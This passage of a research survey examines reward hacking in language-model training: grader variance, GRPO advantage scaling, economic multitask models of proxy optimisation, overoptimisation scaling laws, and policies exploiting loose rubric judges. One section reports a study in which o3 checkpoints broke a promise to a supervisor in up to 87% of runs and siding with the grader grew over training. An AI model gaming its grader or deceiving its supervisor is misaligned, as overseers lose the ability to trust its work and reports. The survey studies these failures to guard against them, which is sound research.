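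Var(r) = ½ · E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as the proxy reward, and it holds even if the grader ranks every pair correctly. For example, if a grader scores two good answers 0.500 and 0.501, training can be very slow even when that ranking is correct.

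To test this, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained five less accurate reward models on its preferences. They also squeezed ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate grader with a reward variance of 0.111. ArmoRM's variance was 0.256, and those of the five trained models ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. A policy based on Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, improved much more slowly with the squeezed scores than with the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of those models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

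Across these graders, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The second correlation was negative partly because the experiment included a perfectly accurate grader designed to be a poor training signal. A combination of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. High variance without accuracy didn't help for long. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance increased proxy reward the most but, because it was inaccurate, did not increase true reward the most.

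Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the source of the variance matters more than its size. Their simple model shows how noise comes to make up more of the variance during training. If half of a policy's responses are good and half are one step worse, the difference in quality contributes 0.25 to the variance, in units of s², and the grader's errors contribute 1/12, or 0.083, so a quarter of the variance is noise. Once 95% of responses are good, quality contributes only 0.048 and noise makes up 64%. Two thirds of groups of eight then contain only good responses. Merged scores would give no signal in those groups, while any differences between raw scores would be entirely noise.

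GRPO makes this worse by dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation, which enlarges tiny gaps. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, when scores contain random errors, the minimum noise in the updates is inversely proportional to a prompt's reward variance. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from recommendation, where the reward is the share of people who named a suggested item. If one of 40 people named an item and nobody named the others in the group, that item gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. A run with this scaling diverged after about 850 steps, but one that also controlled list length trained normally.

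A reward can also be too coarse for learning to start. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a question-answering policy that received a task reward only for answers that exactly matched the reference. With four attempts per question, its task reward stayed at zero for several hundred steps. When the researchers gave partial credit for overlapping words, the average task reward was 0.23 by step 5. Learning is fastest when scores within a group of attempts vary most. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that right-or-wrong scores vary most when half the attempts succeed. Partial credit therefore helps most on tasks that the policy nearly always fails, while merging scores is safest on tasks where it already does well.

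Some training methods increase the influence of small gaps between scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one that replaces scores with their ranks, on the grounds that reward models learn from comparisons and so only the order of their scores is trustworthy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes widening the gaps between similar outputs, and argues that random errors cancel out over many responses. This argument holds only for random errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that if a right-or-wrong grader errs at random but does better than chance, its errors slow learning without changing its direction. If a reward model consistently scores hedged answers higher, that bias doesn't cancel out, and both methods would amplify it.

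### Teaching a reward model how large a gap should be

Merging corrects scores after the reward model has produced them. Another approach is to train the model on how much better one response is, including when the two are about equal. Ordinary preference data doesn't record this. Meta tried adding a margin for Llama 2, but someone had to choose the size of each gap by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the model learn those sizes from annotators' comparisons on a seven-level scale, from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) had already extended the usual training loss to graded labels.

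The method learns six thresholds ζ along with the reward model. If the first response outscores the second by a gap g, the probability that an annotator chooses level k or lower is

P(level ≤ k) = σ(ζ_k − g)

where ζ_k is the threshold just above level k. Suppose that the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. A gap of 2 then gives an 11% chance of "about equal", 20% of "slightly better", 35% of "better", 27% of "significantly better" and 8% of any verdict in favour of the second response. When the thresholds are symmetric, as in the most successful version, a pair with the label "about equal" has its lowest loss at a gap of zero, so training directly discourages oversensitivity.

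These models' thresholds divide the gaps between responses into levels, but each response keeps a continuous score. This is an important difference from discretised models, although Viswanathan and colleagues call the two structurally identical. Two equally good responses should get closer scores, but almost never the same one, and GRPO can still enlarge the remaining difference.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the symmetric version with three older ways of using graded labels, on three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. It had the best average in 7 of the 12 comparisons. It made 35% fewer errors on RewardBench than standard Bradley-Terry training (282 instead of 433), and the average margin of its errors was 87% smaller (0.50 instead of 3.83). The difference in margins is harder to interpret because a reward model's scores have no fixed unit, so scaling down all the scores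 would also shrink the margins.

On 448 new pairs, the model predicted the annotators' exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Fitting thresholds to a finished reward model achieved 16.1% and 48.7% at best. Graded labels therefore carry rough information about the size of a difference. These tests measured only the grader, so they don't show whether it would train better policies.

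### Signal or noise

The two theories disagree about how fine a reward signal should be, and each assumes its answer. Zhang and colleagues make the proxy score a function of true quality, so equally good outputs always get equal scores and oversensitivity can't occur. They also treat quality as continuous, so almost no two outputs are equally good, and outputs with tied scores almost always differ in quality. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that quality comes in steps, so any difference in scores between outputs on the same step is noise by definition.

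The effect of merging the top tenth of outputs into one group depends on how well the grader's ranking matches their quality. If the grader ranks them correctly, merging lowers the quality of a strongly optimised policy from 1.0 to 0.95. If they are all equally good, merging doesn't change quality. If the grader ranks them in reverse order, merging raises quality from 0.90 to 0.95. Merging therefore helps when the output the grader scores highest in a group is worse, on average, than a random choice from that group.

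Purely random preferences would make no difference in this example, because the policy would settle on an arbitrary member of the top tenth, with an average quality of 0.95. Such preferences become harmful when the policy can exaggerate a favoured feature beyond anything in its original outputs, as it did with hedging.

The two groups also worked on different kinds of tasks. When selecting general prompts, Zhang and colleagues kept only those with an objectively better response and excluded creative writing. Viswanathan and colleagues tested their policies on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, where all correct responses count as equally good. Small differences among the top responses are more likely to be signal in Zhang and colleagues' tasks and noise in Viswanathan and colleagues', so the results don't contradict each other.

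The methods also conflict less than the arguments do. A rubric of yes-or-no criteria already gives scores in steps, and answers that meet the same criteria tie even if their styles differ. A developer could use both methods, since Zhang and colleagues add a step only when GPT-4.1 can name what separates two answers, and the clustering method removes differences in the reward model's scores that may be unjustified.

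A finer scale helps only if its extra distinctions carry new information. The judges that moved from a five-point to a ten-point scale broke many ties almost at random, while GPT-5 resolved most of its tied scores correctly when it compared the responses directly. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate responses with equal rubric totals without further judging. The method, borrowed from educational testing, estimates how hard each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. The reward is the overall quality level that best explains a response's pattern of passes and failures, so two responses that meet the same number of criteria can earn different rewards.

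With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, training with this method met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than training with the usual weighted total. With two other policies, the difference was −0.2 and +0.1 points. Yazdani and colleagues ran each condition only once, so even the larger gain could partly be due to chance. Their method also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. If one response is more accurate but less clear than another, the pattern of passes doesn't show which matters more to the user, so breaking the tie would impose a preference that nobody chose.

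## What optimisation does to differences the grader misses

When a grader gives a careful answer and a careless one the same score, the reward favours neither. Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy with such ties will rank some policies wrongly, but not that training will find those policies. The usual argument that it will has four premises:

1. The quality of an output has several parts.
2. The grader registers only some of them.
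3. Optimisation is effective, so the policy gets better at whatever raises its score.
4. The parts compete for something limited, such as length, computation or the steps an agent can take.

If all four hold, the policy should move effort towards the parts that count, and the others should get worse.

Suppose a policy divides its effort between writing clearly, a, and checking facts, b, where a + b can't exceed 1. True quality is √a + √b, so each extra bit of effort on either task helps less than the one before. The grader measures only √a.

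| Stage | a | b | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Spare effort used up | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 1.38 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| *Best possible* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| *Proxy at its maximum, no shared budget* | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.55 |

True quality rises at first, then falls below its starting level. The policy begins with 0.4 units of spare effort and can put them all into writing without checking the facts any less. After that, true quality stays above its starting level until b has fallen to about 0.01. In the last row, writing and checking have separate limits of 1, so optimisation neither raises nor lowers b. It stays at 0.3, and true quality rises to 1.55.

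The first two premises hold for most tasks. The third holds only partly, because training often stops well before the proxy reaches its maximum. The fourth varies most. A policy writing a summary under a strict word limit has to leave something out, but a policy with no limit can often add what the grader likes without removing anything. An agent gains from skipping an eligibility check only if steps are penalised or it can use the saved step to raise its score.

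### Teachers, contractors and recommender systems

The argument comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

The two economists prove that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus, even when the bonus is based on a good measurement. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worthless. Both tasks draw on the same limited attention, so any bonus for punctuality makes the builder focus entirely on finishing on time. With a fixed wage, the builder still does some work, because people don't mind a certain amount of it, and is willing to divide that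 effort as the homeowner prefers. The closest equivalent in a policy is the habits it brings from earlier training.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes fewer than L of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

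The harm depends on how low quality falls when the missing attribute is at its minimum. In the example above, neglecting the facts lowers quality by at most one unit. If quality were ln a + ln b instead, it would fall from −2.4 to −6.9 when b reached 0.001, and to −9.2 at 0.0001. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if the missing attribute can fall far enough, the loss has no limit exactly when the feasible states above any given level of utility form a bounded set. Roughly, this condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

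They illustrate the model with a recommender system whose value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, for a total of 16. If the system optimises a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement, and the two values in each pair stay equal, the total rises to 20 when all four reach 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

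Two remedies follow from the same model. One is to hold the missing attributes fixed, which would stop the two-part example at 1.38, but this is hard when nobody has a full list of them. The other is to keep changing the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the moment. Once the policy has used its spare effort, further effort adds quality at a rate of 0.91 if it goes into checking facts and 0.60 if it goes into writing. Switching the grader to facts at that point would raise true quality until the two rates were equal.

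### Which axioms carry the result

Wang and Huang apply the economists' argument to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* and conclude that distortion is inevitable. Their first four axioms are close to the premises above: quality has at least two dimensions, the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does, the policy responds to the evaluation, and its effort is finite. They also assume that the policy acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, with these weights:

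- for a quality the grader registers: λr + (1 − λ)w
- for a quality it misses: (1 − λ)w

Here w is a quality's true importance and r is its weight in the reward. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the policy's behaviour, as opposed to goals the policy shares with its developer. Wang and Huang prove that the qualities the grader misses get less effort than under the best allocation, and that true quality falls short of its maximum.

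This result shows only that the trained policy is worse than an ideal one, not that it is worse than the policy before training. If λ is 0.5 and the other weights are 1, the policy in the two-part example maximises √a + 0.5√b. It chooses a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, which gives a true quality of 1.34, below the maximum of 1.41 but well above the initial 1.10. With these numbers, training lowers true quality only if λ is above about 0.9.

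The axioms alone don't imply the result. A grader that reports the single number √a + √b reduces two dimensions to one, so it satisfies the second axiom, yet a policy that maximises this score makes the best possible choice. The result depends on an assumption built into the weights, that a missed quality contributes nothing to the reward. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by saying that any single score covers only one dimension, but the policy in their own model already maximises a single total.

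They also propose a *distortion index*, the policy's weight on a quality divided by its true importance. Developers could estimate r from a reward model's gradients, w by asking experts, and λ by comparing the policy's behaviour with and without evaluation. The index is useful for ranking qualities by risk, but it is wrong to conclude, as they do, that a registered quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. If r is 0.8 for writing and λ is 0.5, the index for writing is 0.9, yet writing gets 76% of the effort when the ideal is 50%. Writing gets too much because the index for facts is even lower, at 0.5.

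The fifth axiom concerns agents with many tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does some fraction α of the pairs of tools:

number of dimensions ≥ T + α · T(T − 1)/2

If each tool and each pair of tools adds one dimension, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain tools, unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

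Coverage may well fall, but the conclusion about severity doesn't follow. Counting dimensions treats them as equally important, although many pairs of tools rarely matter in the same task. One check on the outcome, such as whether the right customer got the right refund, can cover many interactions at once. The proof also assumes that the loss grows with the share of uncovered dimensions, which the earlier result doesn't establish. The paper proposes, as future work, giving one model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody evaluates.

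### Ties and small gaps in training

The economic models describe where optimisation ends up. What happens along the way depends on how the training algorithm uses the scores. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives these advantages in three groups of eight:

| Scores | Best response | Each of the others | Best response, without dividing | Each of the others, without dividing |
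|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 8s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 9, seven 8s | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| One 10, seven 0s | 2.65 | −0.38 | 8.75 | −1.25 |

A one-point gap between two good responses produces the same advantages as a ten-point gap between a perfect response and seven failures. A difference the grader misses produces no advantage, however serious the difference is.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that three popular algorithms differ in how they treat the standard deviation of rewards within a group. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight solutions would be all correct or all wrong. These groups give no signal, even if some of the correct solutions are much better explained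 than others.

Dividing by the standard deviation does little harm when scores are either right or wrong. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, a factor of 1.51 according to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. Reward models produce much smaller gaps between scores. With these scores, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division raised the policy's win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on general prompts and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing.

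Ties can also change a policy without any competition for effort. Suppose a policy answers a question carelessly but correctly 30% of the time, carefully and correctly 10% of the time, and wrongly 60% of the time. The grader scores both kinds of correct answer 1 and wrong answers 0. The ideal policy under a KL penalty would keep careless correct answers three times as common as careful ones, so careful answers would approach 25% of the total as wrong answers became rarer.

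Ordinary gradient training doesn't keep those odds. In the simplest case, each answer has its own adjustable number (a logit), and the average update to that number is proportional to

probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

The average score starts at 0.4, so the updates are 0.18 for the careless answer, 0.06 for the careful one and −0.24 for the wrong one. Both correct answers have the same score, but the careless one gains three times as much because the policy produces it three times as often. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, careful answers have fallen from 10% to 4%. The numbers would differ in a real language model, where the answers share weights, but the calculation shows that equal scores can favour whichever habit was already more common.

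A reward model that scores one response at a time can't detect whether a policy keeps giving the same answer, so variety is a good test case. In the same 2025 experiments, GRPO raised the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 32.6% to 57.0%, while the average number of distinct answers per prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. When the researchers included variety in the reward and stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the model averaged 5.49 distinct answers and its win rate was 65.3%. On a separate set of hard prompts, it did slightly worse than with GRPO (31.1% against 33.9%). Quality and variety therefore hardly conflicted here, and variety probably fell under GRPO because the reward didn't account for it.

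### When true quality falls

The best-known measurements of true quality under optimisation are from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models. The true reward rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the results:

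- best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For instance, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n selection peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. The researchers chose the first formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it also fitted a later test with up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues also explain why random error can't account for the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance. On average, half of every gain in the proxy is then a gain in the true reward, so the true reward keeps rising. A fall requires another kind of error, such as one that grows in the unusual outputs that optimisation favours. The experiment doesn't show that qualities the proxy missed caused the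 fall, since all the reward models read the same text in full.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to this picture. They prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising K above ln(1 + 2pM) doesn't raise this limit. More data raises it slowly. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by 37%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward, the peak gain closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well.

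This work is about errors caused by too few comparisons. If the grader never receives the relevant part of an output, more comparisons of the same kind won't reveal it.

### Does a penalty on drift protect missed qualities?

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, which helps preserve good habits that the grader misses, but it restrains good changes as much as bad ones. Suppose an agent skips the eligibility check in 5% of runs, and skipping raises its score by 0.05 because it can spend the saved step on something the grader rewards. The optimal policy skips the check in 8% of runs with a penalty weight of β = 0.1, and in 89% with β = 0.01. The stronger penalty would also hold a useful habit to 8% if it started at 5% and earned the same extra 0.05.

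In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't produce a policy with a higher true reward at the same distance from the initial policy, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early still helps. In the two-part example, it gives a true quality of 1.38 instead of 1.00. But the developer can't use the proxy reward to decide when to stop, because it rises throughout training.

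### When seen and unseen qualities go together

A quality the grader misses can also improve if the effort that raises the score helps it too. Suppose that explaining a claim clearly also exposes weak evidence, so each unit of effort on writing also counts as half a unit of checking. True quality becomes √a + √(b + a/2). Putting all the effort into writing now raises it from 1.22 to 1.71, which is the best possible result. No distortion remains in this example, although Wang and Huang maintain that such links only reduce distortion unless the correlation is perfect. If each unit of writing counts as only a fifth of a unit of checking, the policy ends at 1.45, slightly below the best possible 1.50.

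Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for how strongly to reward the measured task in such cases. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus rate is

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of extra effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how quickly each task gets harder as effort on the other increases, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as effort on it increases. If B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1, the best rate is 1 when the tasks are independent (C₁₂ = 0), 0.5 when they compete (C₁₂ = 0.5) and 1.5 when each makes the other easier (C₁₂ = −0.5).

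The formula depends on how people produce the two qualities, which can't be inferred from a correlation in existing outputs. Polite answers may tend to be accurate, for instance, but a policy can learn to be polite without checking anything. Accuracy is safer if the policy can't easily score well without it, as when code has to pass a broad set of tests that the policy can't see.

### Policies that side with the grader

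Besides responding to the scores it receives, the policy could learn to work out what a grader rewards and apply this to tasks that were not in its training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They measured it at four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

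The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate behaviour it has read about. They set the grader against another party because, in earlier trials, models that learned one party's preference often assumed that the others shared it.

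In the main test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish a coding task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late model already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it learned from the documents, so believing that the grader wanted results hardly changed its behaviour. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

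Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, and results were mixed on the other two. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets it showed a model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader.

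Models trained to hack their rewards also sided with the grader more than the originals did. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in the trained version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points in the trained version and 2 in the original.

The o3 results come from a single training run of a model that is old by late 2026. The study gave models false beliefs about what a grader rewards, and didn't test qualities that a real grader misses. Still, the study makes a high λ more plausible for models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning and no safety training. A model like the late o3 checkpoint might skip an eligibility check just because it believed that the grader reads only the final reply, even if skipping had never earned it a higher score.

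## What rubric rewards miss during training

A rubric is itself a summary, since ten yes-or-no criteria allow only 1,024 patterns of verdicts. It can miss differences in quality because the judge matches a criterion too loosely, giving credit for something the response doesn't contain, or because the rubric omits something that matters. A better judge helps with loose matching but not with omissions.

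In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured loose matching by comparing the training judge's verdicts with those of stronger judges on the same criteria. They measured omissions from the rubric separately, by asking the stronger judges to compare responses without it.

### Credit that stronger judges reject

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. For each subject, they trained one policy with GPT-4o mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same.

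The reference was the majority verdict of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and its errors were usually in giving too much credit. In science, it wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly denied it on 4.4%.

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues then calculated the *exploitation rate*:

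exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it 25 steps earlier. If a policy gains credit for criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with a weight of 3, the rate is 30%. These are the rates over the course of training:

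| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. With GPT-4o mini as the judge in medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Part of the rise may come from how the rate is calculated. A criterion that the judge accepts, rejects and accepts again counts as new each time, so noisy verdicts make up more of the new credit once the policy has learned the criteria it can really meet. But the panel's scores later fell too. In medicine with the weak judge, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

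HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training, shows the same pattern. When the policy was trained with the weak judge, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, but these scores give about 20%. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. Training with the weak judge still improved the policy overall, but more than half of that training brought no further gain.

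The panel's verdicts can be wrong. On about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each subject, its members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80, and GPT-4o mini scored about 75. The panel was no closer to the experts than the strong judge was, so some of the credit it rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training against a judge with known biases, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

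### How judges match criteria too loosely

Across the four runs, the training judges gave credit that the panel unanimously rejected in 53,447 cases. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case and a smaller model sort the descriptions into types. The examples in this table are invented, and concern a user who asks about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner:

| Failure | Share | Criterion | Response that gets credit |
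|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion met | 36.0% | Warns about bleeding and lists its signs | Warns about bleeding but lists no signs |
| Implied content counted as stated | 34.6% | Tells the user to ask a pharmacist first | Says only that drug interactions can be complicated |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Suggests paracetamol instead | Suggests naproxen, which also raises the risk of bleeding |

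GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both models and hardly changed during training. The most common failure was crediting a criterion that the response only partly met, even though the grading instructions clearly told the judge to give credit only if the response met every part.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested loose matching directly by deleting the evidence. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove the content that the criterion required, leaving the generic statements in place. In a control version, GPT-5.5 removed generic statements and kept the required content. This is how often each judge still gave credit:

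| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-4o mini withdrew credit only 11 percentage points more often when the content a criterion required was removed than when filler was removed. Some of the remaining credit could be deserved if GPT-5.5 failed to delete everything relevant, but probably not most of it. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit.

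A single grading error can reverse the direction of training for a response. Suppose four responses score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the top score includes 0.2 for something the response doesn't contain. That response's advantage in GRPO is 1.41, so training makes it more likely. With the correct score of 0.4, its advantage would be −1, and training would make it less likely.

To address this, Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores for each criterion and count only the lowest: whether the response meets the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Their full method also revises the rubric during training and rewards responses from which a second model can answer factual questions. Compared with training with an unchanging judge, it raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points, and scores on the hard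 part of HealthBench by about 3 points. These figures cover the whole method, so they don't show how much the three scores contributed.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalisation gap*, which needs no grader. The policy first answers each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then compute how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

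gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with the rubric)

If the two averages are −1.3 and −1.0, the gap is −0.3. The size of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

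The method works only if the answers the model writes with the rubric in view are a good target. In medicine, the panel scored these answers 0.75 before training and between 0.79 and 0.83 at later checkpoints of the weak-judge run. Without the rubric, the policy in that run never scored above 0.38. The untrained model could already meet most of the criteria when it knew them, so a large part of what it had to learn was which criteria to expect.

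In all four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise early in training can easily be highly correlated, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training.

Stopping training when the gap peaked brought only a small benefit. In medicine with the weak judge, across three policy sizes, it gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint. Stopping when the training judge's score peaked gave a panel reward 0.45% to 1.81% below the best.

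The gap also can't measure what the rubric omits, because the rubric defines the target. If the criteria encourage long answers full of disclaimers, a policy that learns to write them will close the gap.

### What the list leaves out

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the medical policy that had trained with the strong judge. On 500 prompts, the panel preferred the trained policy 85.8% of the time when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model 78.4% of the time. These are their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7:

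| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger training judge reduced the damage but didn't remove it. In a separate comparison by GPT-5.4, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

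Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics put too much weight on what a response includes and too little on what it avoids. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Only 8.6% rewards avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

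This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They didn't train a policy on rubrics with more penalties to see whether its answers stayed accurate and concise. They also trained each configuration only once.

Some of their results fit a simpler explanation, that the answers got longer and so contained more claims, including more false ones. When a policy met more inclusion criteria on a prompt, it also tended to make more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of its claims that were false stayed about the same (−0.01).

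On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. This is probably because the answers grew only 1.7 times longer, compared with 2.8 times on the original prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on avoidance. But those rubrics can't explain the smaller fall in ratings, because neither the training nor the judges who gave the ratings used them.

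The judges' preference for the untrained model also depends partly on their instructions. The researchers told the judges to look for padding, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Many users would agree with that standard, but it isn't neutral.

### When easy criteria make up for a critical one

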